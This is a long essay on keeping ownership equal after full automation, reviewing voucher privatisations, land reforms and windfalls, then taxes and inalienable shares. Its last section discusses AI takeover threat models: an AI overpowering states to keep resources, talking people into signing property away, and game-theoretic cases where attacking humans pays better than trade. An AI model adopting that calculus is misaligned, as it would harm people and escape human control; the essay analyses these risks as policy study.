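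Buyers at the auctions up to June 1993 valued all of Russian industry at between $5 billion and $10 billion, about as much as one large American company. They valued ZIL, a maker of trucks and limousines with 103,000 employees, at about $16 million. At the lower valuation of Russian industry, an equal share would have been worth $33 per person. A voucher sold for less than $10 over the same months, because insiders and the state kept most of the shares. An investor could have bought 1 per cent of all the vouchers for $15 million. Boycko and colleagues advised the programme and called it Russia's most successful reform, so they had no motive to exaggerate how little people received.

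Russians had strong reasons to sell their vouchers. Consumer prices rose about 26-fold in 1992 and destroyed most people's savings. The vouchers also had an expiry date, and hardly anyone could judge what a factory was worth. According to The Moscow Times' *The Voucher*, more than 42 million vouchers were traded on the main exchange in Moscow. That would be over a quarter of the total if no voucher was traded twice. The price of a voucher reached nearly 50,000 roubles in March 1994 and fell to 20,000 by 1 June. A week later it rose by nearly 16,000 in a day, after the mayor of Moscow softened his opposition to the scheme. The factories had not changed, so people who had sold a few days earlier lost money through bad timing.

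Some managers tried to keep outsiders from buying shares. The managers of a hotel in central Moscow with 154 employees, the second most valuable company sold by June 1993, disguised its name before the auction, presumably so that they could buy the shares cheaply themselves. Managers also bought shares from their workers afterwards.

Small shareholders in Russia who kept their shares often had no way to collect the profits. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had supported rapid privatisation, but in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) they concluded that it leads to massive self-dealing in a country without good controls. The people who run a company might, for example, sell its oil cheaply to a firm of their own. In *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 investment funds with shares in about 5,000 companies and found that even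 these professional investors had little influence, because insiders controlled the firms. Banning the sale of vouchers would not have made managers pay dividends, though it would have stopped people from selling too cheaply.

Russian flats had a very different history. From 1991, tenants could take ownership of their state-owned homes at little or no cost and were then free to sell them. The flats were far from equal, and criminals cheated some elderly owners out of theirs, but well over four-fifths of Russian households still own their homes. A family living in a flat knows what it is for and gets the whole benefit without relying on a manager. People may therefore keep an asset they are free to sell if they can use it and understand its value, and in those respects a distant galaxy is much more like a voucher than a flat.

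Under full automation, a basic income and good AI advice might keep many people from selling their shares cheaply, but someone who controlled an automated company could still divert its profits, as the Russian managers did.

### The oil and metal companies

Russia's best-known privatisation scandal came later and did not involve vouchers. *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman, 2010) examines deals from 1995 and 1996 in which the government borrowed about $800 million and pledged stakes in 12 large companies as security. When the government did not repay the loans, the lenders auctioned the stakes, usually to themselves, and rigged the auctions to keep other bidders out.

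For the five companies with the best data, the winners paid about $727 million less than the stakes were worth on the stock market in October 1995, or roughly $5 for every Russian. About three-quarters of that discount went to the Soviet-era managers of two oil companies, LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz, and the rest went to the bankers and traders usually called the oligarchs. Treisman adds that governments elsewhere have also sold state companies at an average discount of about a third. Buyers in Russia also faced unusual risks, because many people expected the Communists to win the 1996 election and cancel the deals.

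The stakes later became far more valuable. By 2005 they would have made up about 7 per cent of the Russian stock market, worth some $38 billion, or about $270 per Russian. Ordinary shareholders could in principle have gained at the same rate. A $10 holding in a fund that tracked the Russian stock index in November 1995 would have grown to about $350 by May 2008. But for three years after the auctions, the winners tried to squeeze out small shareholders.

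Treisman and Andrei Shleifer, an adviser on the voucher scheme, have written about these deals together, and Treisman judges the new owners less harshly than most observers do. Still, the deals probably explain only a small part of Russia's rising inequality, because they covered a small part of the economy and income gaps had already widened sharply by 1995. The deals depended on connections and a rigged sale, and both would be at least as useful if labour lost its value.

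### Czech vouchers and the funds that collected them

The Czech government's scheme should have avoided some of the Russian problems. In two rounds between 1992 and 1994, adults could pay about $35 for a booklet of points to spend on company shares. Staff did not get half of each company first, and nobody could legally sell their points to another person.

Control became concentrated anyway, because people could hand their points to investment funds. The fund group Harvard Capital and Consulting, which had no connection with the university, promised people ten times what they had spent if they gave it their points and waited a year and a day. Rival funds made similar offers. In the first round, people assigned about 72 per cent of all points to funds. State-controlled banks ran several of the largest funds.

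Many managers then moved assets out of the companies and funds they controlled, which Czechs called "tunnelling". Viktor Kožený, the founder of the Harvard funds, left for the Bahamas, and a Czech court later convicted him of fraud in his absence. The small investors still had a claim on paper, but they had lost the assets behind it to tunnelling, not by selling their points for too little.

Czech incomes stayed fairly equal despite the looting, with a Gini coefficient of around 0.25 in later decades, among the lowest in the world. Most people lived on wages, pensions and benefits, so losing a small stake in a factory did little harm to their standard of living. Under full automation, the same fraud could take away the whole income of a family that lived on its shares.

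### Allotments of Native American land

The General Allotment Act of 1887, usually called the Dawes Act, split reservations that tribes had held in common into private plots. The head of a family typically received 160 acres, a single adult 80 and a child 40. Congress expected owners to sell too soon and have nothing left, so they could not sell for 25 years, while the government held each plot in trust.

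Native Americans lost about two-thirds of their land between 1887 and 1934, when Congress ended the policy. Their holdings fell from about 138 million acres to about 48 million. About 60 million of the lost acres were "surplus" land, which the government took from tribes or opened to settlers after it had handed out the plots. About 27 million acres were plots that later passed out of Native American ownership, so most of the loss did not come from owners selling their plots.

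Even those later transfers were often not free choices. A 1906 law let officials end the waiting period early for owners they judged "competent", sometimes without the owner's consent. The land then became taxable, and owners who could not pay the tax lost it. In Oklahoma, courts appointed guardians for many Native American landowners, and some guardians stole from the people they were supposed to protect. The Dawes Act is therefore weak evidence that people squander equal shares, and much stronger evidence that a waiting period gives little protection when the government enforcing it wants the land for somebody else.

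Plots that stayed in trust gained more and more owners, because when an owner died, the heirs usually inherited fractions of the whole plot instead of separate pieces. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the US Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract with 439 owners, a third of whom received less than 5 cents a year in rent. The government spent about 16 times as much on administering the tract as the tract earned. Goldstein and Salib's warning about resources with too many owners fits this case. Heirs could split a galaxy much more easily, but only if the rules let them take separate stars.

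None of this depended on the value of labour. A community without wages would, if anything, be easier to dispossess, because its members could not earn money to pay taxes or buy land back.

### Farms in South Korea and Taiwan

In South Korea and Taiwan, farmland remained fairly equally distributed for decades after the government redistributed it. South Korea's land reform of 1949–50 limited each farm to about 3 hectares. Tenants could buy the land they worked by paying 30 per cent of a year's harvest in each of five years. The government paid landlords in bonds, which lost most of their value to inflation during the Korean War. By common estimates, the Gini coefficient for farmland fell from about 0.73 in 1945 to 0.38 in 1965.

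The law prevented a quick reversal. New owners could not sell or mortgage their land before they had paid for it, nobody could own more than the limit, and renting land out was mostly illegal. People found ways around the restrictions on renting, and tenants were farming more than a third of the country's farmland by 1990, but the great estates did not return.

Taiwan had a similar limit of about 3 hectares for ordinary rice land. From 1953, tenants bought the land above the limit, paying two and a half times its yearly harvest over ten years. They could not resell it until they had paid in full. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from about two-fifths to a sixth.

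Taiwan's land reform also allows something close to a controlled comparison of assets with and without resale restrictions. The government paid landlords 70 per cent of their compensation in bonds and 30 per cent in shares of four state companies, which they were free to sell. Many small landlords did not know what the shares were worth and quickly sold them at a discount. A few wealthy families bought enough to control companies such as Taiwan Cement. Ownership of the farmland, which had resale restrictions, stayed widely spread. The farmland and the shares went to different groups, so the restrictions may not explain the whole difference.

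These cases show that an equal division can last, but only one kind of asset stayed equally divided. In South Korea, businessmen with political connections bought former Japanese factories cheaply in the 1950s, and some of them built the conglomerates that came to dominate the economy. Farming meanwhile shrank to a small part of national income. Incomes remained relatively equal in both countries, largely because factories hired enormous numbers of people and wages rose. If labour had no value, equal farms would do little for equality unless farms produced much of the income. A rule protecting equal shares would then have to cover robots and power plants as well as farms.

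### Shares that nobody could sell

In 1971 the US Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's native peoples by giving them about 44 million acres and $962.5 million. With roughly 80,000 people enrolled, that came to about 550 acres and $12,000 per person. The money and land went to new corporations, 12 of them covering regions of Alaska and about 200 covering villages. Each eligible person alive on 18 December 1971 generally got 100 shares in a regional corporation.

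The law banned sales of the shares for 20 years. As the ban neared its end, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and their land, as settlers had bought plots under the Dawes Act. Congress changed the law in 1987 so that the ban would continue unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. No regional corporation has lifted the ban, and after more than half a century the shares still belong almost entirely to Alaska Natives and their families.

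Holdings have become less equal in other ways. Shareholders can leave shares to their heirs or give them to close relatives, so one person may have several hundred shares and another none. Children born after the 1971 cutoff received no shares in their own right unless a corporation voted to issue new ones, as several have. George had objected that the living cannot settle the claims of people not yet born, and this became a practical problem within one generation.

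The regions also had unequal luck. Congress required each regional corporation to share 70 per cent of its income from timber and minerals with the others, but not its profits from other businesses. In 2000 the corporation for the Cook Inlet region, around Anchorage, paid about $50,000 to each holder of 100 shares after a successful investment in telephone companies, whereas the Bering Straits corporation had gone bankrupt in the 1980s. Because shareholders could not sell their shares, they could not spread their risk by swapping a few for shares in another region's corporation.

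Luck, inheritance and date of birth would matter just as much if nobody could earn wages. But equal blocks of shares lasted a long time under a rule that shareholders chose to keep, although they could have abolished it.

### Georgia's land lottery

The best evidence on what people do with a windfall comes from Georgia. In 1832 the state held a lottery to give away land that belonged to the Cherokee, whom soldiers expelled six years later. Nearly every white man who qualified entered, while the law excluded slaves, free black people and Native Americans. Officials put about 85,000 names into one drum. They filled a second drum with 18,309 slips for plots of 160 acres and enough blanks to match the number of names, then drew one slip from each drum at a time. About one man in five won, and a winner could sell his claim at once without seeing the land.

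Bleakley and Ferrie (2013), in *Up from Poverty?*, used the 1850 census to find 14,306 men who had probably been eligible, and matched 1,758 of them to the published list of winners. The winners were about $700 richer on average, which was close to the value of a plot and nearly five years' pay for an unskilled worker. But the poorest third of winners were as poor as the poorest third of losers. Winners were no richer than losers at the 25th percentile, about $200 richer at the median and over $500 richer at the 75th percentile. The Gini coefficient was higher among winners than among losers.

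This result is surprising because an equal gift that everybody keeps should lower the coefficient. Either some winners at the bottom lost or spent what they had won, or they rose and others fell to take their places. Bleakley and Ferrie cannot rule out the second explanation. The census also recorded only land and slaves, so it would have missed any winnings held as livestock or savings.

Bad luck alone is an unlikely explanation. To wipe out nearly all the gains at the bottom, it would have had to ruin about 15 per cent of these men every year. At that rate, around 80 per cent of poor men would have lost almost everything over the following decade, but fewer than 30 per cent did. The men at the bottom had also claimed their plots about as often as the others. Bleakley and Ferrie think the most likely explanation is differences in skills, including the ability to wait for a reward and avoid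 obviously bad decisions. This is a reasonable inference, but they do not measure those skills.

The gain also disappeared within a generation. Bleakley and Ferrie (2015), in *Shocking Behavior*, found that the winners' sons were no richer in 1860 or 1870 than the losers' sons. The Civil War cannot be the whole reason, since it had not begun in 1860. Winners had slightly more children but were no more likely to send them to school, and their grandchildren were no more likely to be able to read.

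These results are mixed evidence on equal shares. A windfall did not permanently lift the poorest winners, but it did not create lasting family fortunes either. Losers' sons could keep up partly because they could work, an opportunity that full automation would remove. Automation would also make farming skill worthless. AI advisers could prevent many bad decisions, but some people would still strongly prefer to spend now.

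### Fortunes that came back

Revolutions provide another test of the same question, because they level wealth but leave families otherwise as they were. After 1949 the Chinese Communists took land from landlords and rich peasants and gave it to the poor. The Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976, closed schools and persecuted people from formerly rich families. Alberto Alesina and four co-authors traced what happened to those families in *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020). An NBER summary of their work, *Riches to Rags and Back Again*, reports that the children of the old elite earned 18 per cent less than their peers, but the grandchildren earn about a sixth more than people whose grandparents were not in the elite.

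The study attributes the recovery to knowledge and attitudes that parents passed on, and to ties between relatives. One of its examples is Huang Guangyu, who collected rubbish as a child and later founded a large chain of electronics shops. His father had inherited nothing and had no formal education.

A lead of a sixth is small, though, compared with the gap between a landlord and a landless labourer before the revolution. Most of the levelling lasted, and China's much wider inequality today has other causes. The families recovered largely by studying and earning more, which they could not do if nobody earned wages, although thrift and useful relatives would still help them.

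Chinese elites had survived an earlier collapse in a similar way. In *People versus Places*, Shiue and Keller (2025) study families after the fall of the Ming dynasty in 1644. Families that suffered more destruction turned more to the examinations for government posts, and taught their children to do the same. The regions that suffered most stayed worse off for much longer than the families did. Officials earned a wage, but they also had power over other people's property, and such power could remain valuable after AI had eliminated wages.

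The clearest evidence for connections comes from the American South, where slaves made up about half of all wealth before the Civil War. Emancipation wiped out that wealth, almost everywhere without compensation. Between 1860 and 1870, wealth fell by 38 per cent for the typical white Southern household and by 75 per cent for one at the 90th percentile. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) compared families that were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. The larger slaveholders lost more, yet by 1900 their sons had caught up. In the published version, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021) describe the sons' recovery as almost complete and find no gap among the grandsons by 1940.

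Inherited business skill does not explain this well. The families being compared had equal wealth before the war, and the pattern was similar in towns, where the other families were often merchants or manufacturers who should have been just as capable. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families that had lost less, and such ties helped people raise money for new businesses and move into office jobs. This evidence is suggestive, since marriages were not random.

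The comparison is also only between rich white families, most of whom kept their land. When the Southern families are compared with Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860, about a quarter of the fathers' losses still showed among their sons in 1900 and a tenth among their grandsons in 1940.

Freed slaves in the South received hardly any land, because plans to break up the plantations had failed by 1866. The Cherokee Nation, by then in what is now Oklahoma, let its freed slaves, who started with nothing else, farm unclaimed tribal land. In 1880 they owned more than freed slaves in the South, and the racial wealth gap was much smaller in the Cherokee Nation. The gap remained smaller than in the South in 1900, so a modest grant of land made a difference for at least two decades.

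Southern legislatures gave landowners first claim on their tenants' crops and made it harder for black workers to leave an employer. Ager and colleagues suggest that close ties among former slaveholders helped them lobby for such laws. Under full automation nobody would need laws to keep labour cheap, but every income would depend on rules about property and tax, so a group that could shape those rules in its favour would gain even more than the planters did.

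## Rules that would keep shares from concentrating

The equal farms of South Korea and Taiwan lasted partly because the law restricted sales. Such a law prevents cheap sales but doesn't address saving, inheritance or unequal returns. Other rules do, but rich people can avoid most of them by moving their capital to a country without the rule.

### Shares that nobody may sell

The critic of AI 2040 would make shares of space inalienable. Their owners could not sell them, pledge them for loans or lease them out for a thousand years. Americans already cannot sign over their Social Security benefits, and most countries ban the sale of kidneys. The critic puts shares of space in the same class because the energy from a share determines how long its owner can live.

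A ban on selling shares prevents only the inequality that comes from sales. If Emma and Frank must each keep their 2.5 galaxies but may reinvest what the galaxies produce, Emma will still end up owning far more of what is built with that output. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, say that people should be unable to transfer their universal basic capital or accumulate more of it, because otherwise its effect on income inequality would collapse.

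Owners could also evade the rule by keeping the title and selling everything that makes it valuable. A billionaire might pay Dana $625 today for all the energy her galaxies will ever produce. To prevent this, courts would have to refuse to enforce long contracts for output, as well as sales of the title. Few buyers would pay much for a promise they could not enforce, so the rule would work without police having to catch anyone. But owners who can promise nothing about future output cannot insure it or hire a company to mine their galaxies, so the law would have to allow some contracts and limit their length.

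The main objection is that a ban blocks useful trades, especially in galaxies that an owner on Earth could never use. Allowing swaps would recover some of the lost gains. In 1994 the economist John Roemer proposed a form of market socialism in which citizens would hold coupons exchangeable for shares in investment funds but not for cash. Owners of galaxies could likewise trade a near one for several distant ones, but not for cash. Some would still make bad swaps or take secret payments, but a poor person could not legally sell a galaxy to pay the rent.

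Another compromise would protect only part of each share. A commenter on Guthmann's *In Defense of ASI Socialism* (2026) suggests giving everyone a slice of the solar collectors around the Sun, a star in the Milky Way and a galaxy, and letting people sell them separately. A government could then forbid people to sell their slice of the collectors but let them sell the star and the galaxy. An equal slice of the Sun's output would be about 2,000 times the power humanity uses now, which would be enough for anyone by almost any standard. The critic would still object that the buyers of galaxies would live far longer.

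### Waiting periods and instalments

A waiting period would stop people from selling their shares before they understood what they had, or before a citizen's dividend made them rich enough to refuse $625. It would have no effect on later sales. Buyers could also get around it by paying now for a promise to hand over the share on the first permitted day, unless courts refused to enforce such promises.

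Releasing space in instalments gives people who sold too cheaply another chance, but the effect weakens with each round. Suppose that governments divide each instalment equally, all instalments are the same size, and a few buyers acquire everything before the next one arrives. By the formula for equal grants, the Gini coefficient for space just after the nth instalment is

(n − 1) ÷ n.

The measure of inequality is 0.5 after the second instalment, 0.67 after the third and 0.9 after the tenth. Each instalment would have to be as large as all the earlier ones combined to bring it back to 0.5 every time. If people could sell their right to future instalments, the buyers could acquire everything in the first round.

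### Taxing large fortunes

Taxes can act on gaps in saving and returns, whatever caused them. If two fortunes grow at yearly rates g₁ and g₂ before tax, and the government takes fractions τ₁ and τ₂ of them at the end of each year, the ratio between them stays constant when

(1 + g₁)(1 − τ₁) = (1 + g₂)(1 − τ₂).

Emma's wealth grows by 27 per cent a year and Frank's by 24 per cent. If Frank pays nothing, Emma must pay 1 − 1.24 ÷ 1.27, or about 2.4 per cent of her wealth, each year to cancel the difference. The table shows how other rules could do the same if Frank is exempt and Emma does not change her habits.

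| Rule | What it would require of Emma |
|---|---|
| Yearly tax on capital | 2.4% of her wealth |
| Yearly tax on income from capital | 11% of that income |
| Levy every 10 years | 21% of her wealth |
| Levy every 30 years, like an inheritance tax | 51% of her wealth |
| Minimum spending | 6% of her wealth a year, where she would choose 3% |

A real tax would apply the same schedule to everybody, with higher rates for larger fortunes. Emma and Frank would pay the same rate at first, and the gap between their fortunes would widen until her rate exceeded his by about 2.4 percentage points. If the rate rose by one point each time a fortune doubled, Emma would end up about five times as rich as Frank. If it rose by only a tenth of a point, she would end up more than ten million times as rich. A mildly progressive tax therefore allows enormous inequality, even though it eventually stops the gap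 from growing.

A flat tax on capital can also limit concentration if the government shares the proceeds equally, because equal payments add proportionally more to small fortunes. If nearly everyone saved like Frank and added the payments to their capital, a flat rate of 3 per cent would hold Emma's fortune at about 4.6 times the average. If the rate were below 2.4 per cent, her lead would grow without limit.

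*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares taxes on wealth and income in a computer model where some households consistently earn higher returns than others. Wealth taxes cut the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, while an income tax that funded a basic income barely changed it. The simulated households still earn wages, and Wossnig warns that the results depend on the model's assumptions.

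Growiec and colleagues add that a tax on AI software, such as a charge on each unit of text a model produces, would lose its effect over time. Software is easy to copy onto any available hardware, so in the long run most income would go to owners of chips and robots.

### The cost to growth

Today, a country that saves less ends up poorer than it otherwise would, but in the long run it grows about as fast, because growth comes mainly from technology that saves labour. When growth comes instead from accumulating capital, the growth rate equals the return on capital multiplied by the fraction of that return that people reinvest. A tax that discourages saving then slows growth for as long as it lasts. Trammell and Patel accept slower growth because they see no other way to limit inequality.

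If the return is 30 per cent and the tax leads people to reinvest 80 per cent of their income instead of 90, growth falls from 27 to 24 per cent a year. After 50 years the economy is less than a third as large as it would have been, but still about 47,000 times its original size. The objection is therefore serious for someone who wants to maximize total wealth, but much less so for someone who wants everyone to live well.

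Redistribution has a second drawback if large investors earn higher returns. Capital would then produce more if one owner held all of it, so any tax that spreads it out would give up some of that gain.

### Why a flat consumption tax is not enough

A consumption tax avoids the damage to saving if the government charges the same rate on all consumption in every year. The government then pays the proceeds back in equal amounts. Suppose the tax doubles the price of everything. Someone with $1 million can buy goods worth $500,000 today, or invest the money for a year at 30 per cent and then buy goods worth $650,000. The reward for waiting is still 30 per cent, whereas a 50 per cent tax on capital income would have cut it to 15 per cent.

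Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, prove that in an economy without labour, a constant consumption tax at rate τ is equivalent to a single levy on all existing capital at the rate

τ ÷ (1 + τ).

A tax that doubles prices (τ = 1) amounts to a levy of one half on capital that owners already have. Owners cannot avoid this levy by saving less, so they have no reason to change their plans. Korinek and Lockwood also show that everyone's consumption approaches equality as the tax rate rises without limit.

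But Trammell and Patel point out that a few people still end up with all the capital, as they would without the tax. The tax takes the same fraction of Emma's purchasing power as of Frank's, so it doesn't narrow the difference between their growth rates. Frank also has less reason to keep capital of his own, because he expects a payment every year.

These two results are compatible because one is about consumption and the other is about ownership. If Frank eventually owns nothing and lives on the payments, he can still consume half as much as the average person when τ is 1, and three-quarters as much when τ is 3. A consumption tax may be enough for someone who cares about living standards, but it does not address Anderson's worry about what the owners could do to everyone else.

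The tax rate also has to stay constant. If rich people expect a lower rate in ten years, they will postpone their spending until then. They can also avoid the tax by spending abroad, disguising a holiday home as a business or making untaxed goods at home, and they have more reason to do so as the rate rises. When such problems limit the consumption tax, Korinek and Lockwood recommend adding a modest tax on capital income. The harm from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so a 1 per cent tax raises about a tenth as much money as a 10 per cent tax but does about a hundredth of the harm.

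Owners who reinvest everything pay no consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood consider an extreme case in which AI systems own all the capital and use its output for their own purposes. The government must then tax capital directly, and choosing the rate is like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. In the simplest version of the model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 per cent.

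### Inheritance, trusts and grants to the young

Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances heavily and topping up small ones, with a "baby bonus" for children who inherit nothing. This would narrow gaps between families and give newcomers some capital when they can no longer save from wages. The tax would probably reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital do, because many bequests are unplanned and people generally care less about their heirs' consumption than about their own.

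The tax must be high because governments collect it so rarely. If Emma dies after 30 years, the government has to take about half of her estate to cancel the lead she has built over Frank. If she lives for a thousand years, she will be more than 20 billion times as rich as Frank before anyone taxes her estate.

Trusts don't die, so a tax at death never reaches them. Britain instead charges many trusts up to 6 per cent of their value every ten years. A trust that saved like Emma would have to pay 21 per cent. People can also avoid inheritance tax by giving their wealth away before they die, unless the government taxes gifts the same way.

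Grants to the young would also let families gain a larger share by having more children. Trammell and Patel observe that if governments permanently limited inequality between people, the future might belong to the families with the most children. Today, parents with many children have less to spend on each child's education and leave each a smaller inheritance. If every child received a generous grant, large families would give up much less.

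### Minimum and maximum spending

Governments could make individuals spend part of their wealth, as American law does with foundations. At a 30 per cent return, a 5 per cent minimum would not stop Emma's lead over Frank from growing, but with a 6 per cent minimum her fortune would grow no faster than his.

A rule that let the government confiscate whatever people failed to spend would amount to a 100 per cent tax on saving above a limit. Trammell and Patel think the rule might still be easier to pass than a tax because it is simple and nobody has to call it a tax. But it would waste resources, since Emma would have to consume things she did not want or lose the money. She could most easily avoid the rule by "spending" on something that works like an investment, such as research or a collection of paintings.

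A maximum on annual spending would protect people who might otherwise spend the capital that they and their descendants need to live on. Even a narrow range between the minimum and maximum would allow inequality. If everyone had to spend between 5 and 7 per cent of their wealth each year, the thriftiest would be about five times as rich as the least thrifty after a century.

### Better investments for small savers

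If large investors earn higher returns because the best companies are closed to everyone else, governments could try to open those companies to small investors. Trammell and Patel list several ways to do this. Banks could invest small savers' deposits more freely, and the state could strengthen deposit insurance to cover the extra risk. Regulators could make it easier for fast-growing companies to list their shares, or harder for them to stay private.

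Governments could also tax private companies more heavily. If private companies return 10 per cent a year and public ones 7 per cent, an extra tax of 30 per cent on private returns would make the two equal. The tax would also discourage people from starting companies that need to stay private at first.

Trammell and Ho add that a public fund buying into private companies for small savers could vote their shares together, which millions of separate owners would find hard to organise. But companies might offer the fund only the deals that private investors had already rejected. Even if the policy succeeded completely, it would remove only one source of inequality, since Emma would still save more than Frank.

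### Land and other fixed resources

A tax on land avoids the two main drawbacks of taxing machines, because it doesn't reduce the amount of land and owners can't move land to another country. Korinek and Lockwood would tax radio frequencies, satellite orbits and perhaps unique collections of data for the same reason. It is hard, though, to tax only what nobody can produce. The price of farmland includes its irrigation system, and a heavy tax on mineral deposits could stop people from looking for new ones.

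Such taxes can't raise more than the taxed resource earns. If a field brings in $1,000 a year, nobody will want to own it when the tax is $1,100. All natural resources together earn around 5 per cent of world income, so even a tax that took all of those earnings would provide only about €60 a month per person, based on the World Inequality Lab's estimate of average income.

That limit would rise if people filled the world with solar panels and robot factories, because land and energy would become the scarce inputs. Trammell and Patel expect natural resource owners' share of income to approach 100 per cent eventually, though it could stay low for a long time. Henry George's tax would therefore be too small to restrain the first fortunes made from automation, but it could become the most important tax once everything has an owner.

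### Capital that moves away

People can move their capital away from a tax more easily than they can move themselves, because they can live in one country and invest in another. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines in place and reinvests all the returns in the other country. At a 5 per cent annual return, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after about eight years. At 100 per cent, it has twice as much after seven months and three times as much after a year.

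The machines left behind also wear out. Trammell and Patel cite a finding that AI chips lose about 30 per cent of their value a year, which would leave less than a fifth of their value after five years. Factories would no longer need to be near skilled workers, and some might operate at sea or in space, outside any country's borders.

Wossnig's model assumes that each percentage point of wealth tax eventually drives about 2 per cent of household shareholdings abroad, so a 10 per cent tax would drive out a fifth. The 2 per cent figure is based on responses to existing wealth taxes and is probably far too low for a world in which capital can double in a year.

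Some taxes can work without an agreement between countries. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base companies' contributions to a capital fund on their sales within the country, since a company can't move its customers. They also think permits for chips and robots would be harder to evade than a tax on profits, because companies must buy the permits before building anything. Consumption taxes apply where people live and spend, so one country could keep a flat consumption tax much more easily than a progressive tax on capital, but the flat tax lets ownership concentrate.

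In countries that import AI, foreigners may own the capital that automation adds. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) notes that their income from it would then escape both the local consumption tax and any capital tax that applies only to residents. Wossnig concludes that these countries would have to tax the payments at their source, for example through a charge on digital services or on licence fees that companies send abroad.

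A lasting progressive tax on capital would therefore need most major economies to agree. All of them could gain from a common tax, but each could gain more by charging slightly less than the others. Governments have sometimes forced tax havens to cooperate. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy.

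Threats like that work because tax havens have small economies. Under full automation, a haven could become too powerful to threaten. If it began with 1 per cent of the world's capital and attracted all new investment at a 30 per cent return, it would have half the world's capital in less than three years. Countries would probably have to agree before returns rose that far. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will help by detecting cheating quickly and making promises of punishment more credible, but they call that hope tenuous.

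### Public ownership of everything

If the state owned all capital and paid everyone the same income, nobody could build up a private fortune. The state would also gain any advantages of investing on a large scale. Trammell and Patel point out that state ownership need not mean central planning, because AI entrepreneurs could run competing state-owned businesses and respond to prices. A 100 per cent tax on capital income would divide income in the same way, but private owners would have a strong incentive to hide their income.

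Guthmann proposes such a system, called "ASI socialism" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Just before superintelligence arrives, the state would take long-term control of all capital, then hand that control to the superintelligence under a constitution that required equal distribution. Guthmann argues that equality would be hard to achieve once superintelligence has arrived, because the owners of the first one might be able to direct it towards their own goals.

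Guthmann accepts that public ownership could be inefficient, but thinks that even 1 per cent of what capitalism would produce would give everyone a very good life. If output doubles every year, an economy producing 1 per cent as much is less than seven years behind. The lag would keep growing, however, if public ownership also slowed growth.

The political risk is much greater. A commenter calls the proposal enlightened despotism by a ruler nobody could challenge, and doubts that greater intelligence would settle which distribution is just. Guthmann replies that extreme private wealth could be just as authoritarian, but admits having no firm view on how to keep such a government honest.

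The reply is a fair criticism of private concentration, but the alternative isn't safe either. Equal payments would depend entirely on one institution, and citizens would have no capital of their own if it stopped paying. The proposal also needs a state strong enough to take everything from its richest citizens, and then relies on that state to give up control. Leaving each citizen some inalienable capital would reduce the danger but lose some of the advantages of a single owner.

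## Whether ownership claims would be honoured

Ownership rights, like a ban on selling galaxies or a tax on large fortunes, work only while somebody can enforce them against the strongest party involved. People who plan for equal shares and people who fear a permanent underclass both assume that superhuman AI, or whoever controls it, will keep respecting titles issued by human governments, but that depends on who ends up with the power to decide.

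| Who decides whether titles count | Today's fortunes | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| An AI with no regard for human claims | Worthless | Worthless |
| An AI that acts on its own moral judgement | Last only if the AI thinks them fair | Could come about without a treaty, but on the AI's terms |
| AIs that own property themselves | Last if the AIs fear that theft would spread | Last on the same condition |
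| Lawmakers, through AI that obeys the law | Last until the law changes | Last while lawmakers support them |
| A small group that controls the AI | Last if the group finds them useful | Depend on the group's goodwill |
| A monitoring AI in every star system | Permanent if they buy galaxies under the rules set at launch | Permanent if the rules set at launch require them |

### Why an AI might ignore human titles

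*On Owning Galaxies* argues that property always rests on force. A property title is an entry in a government database, and it binds people because a state will enforce it with police or soldiers. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had better weapons. An AI that could overpower every state could keep the universe for its own use, or give it to people who might later replace that AI with a newer one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, compares trusting property law once such an AI exists to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

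The AI might not have to break the law, because it could talk people into signing everything away in valid contracts. Making shares inalienable would prevent that only if the AI respected the rule against transferring them.

Weak owners sometimes keep their property. Luxembourg is very rich and has almost no army, yet its neighbours leave it alone, partly because they gain from a world in which borders and contracts are respected. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi proposes letting AIs own property so that they have the same reason to respect others' property. Each AI would then fear becoming a victim itself if theft became normal.

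Suppose AIs own 90 per cent of everything and humans own 10 per cent. If the AIs took the human share and divided it among themselves, each would be about 11 per cent richer. For an AI that values wealth in proportion to the amount, the theft is a bad bet if it adds more than a 10 per cent chance of losing everything later. If humans owned only 1 per cent, an added risk of just over 1 per cent would be enough to deter the theft.

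The argument fails if AIs can rob humans without making each other's property less secure. The United States took roughly 1.5 billion acres from Native Americans without making settlers' deeds any less secure. *On Owning Galaxies* similarly expects AIs to recognise one another's claims under rules that leave humans out. A single dominant AI would have nobody to fear. The deterrent is most plausible where human and AI property are hard to separate, as when humans and AIs hold shares in the same companies, whereas a galaxy registered to a human would be much easier to single out.

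Goldstein and Salib reach a similar proposal through game theory in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that by default humans and AIs would each do best by disabling or destroying the other, although the conflict would badly harm both sides. If AIs could own property, make contracts and sue, both sides could expect a long series of small deals, which an attack would end.

Suppose an attack would gain an AI 100 units once, while trade with humans brings it 5 units a year forever. At a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, the trade is worth 125 units, so the AI gains more by keeping the peace. If trade brings only 1 unit a year, it is worth 25 units, and the AI gains more by attacking. Full automation would make trade less valuable to the AI, because humans could no longer offer useful work, and an AI that could win a fight could take their resources instead of trading for them. Rights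 for AIs may therefore do more to keep the peace during the transition to full automation than afterwards.

### An AI with its own sense of fairness

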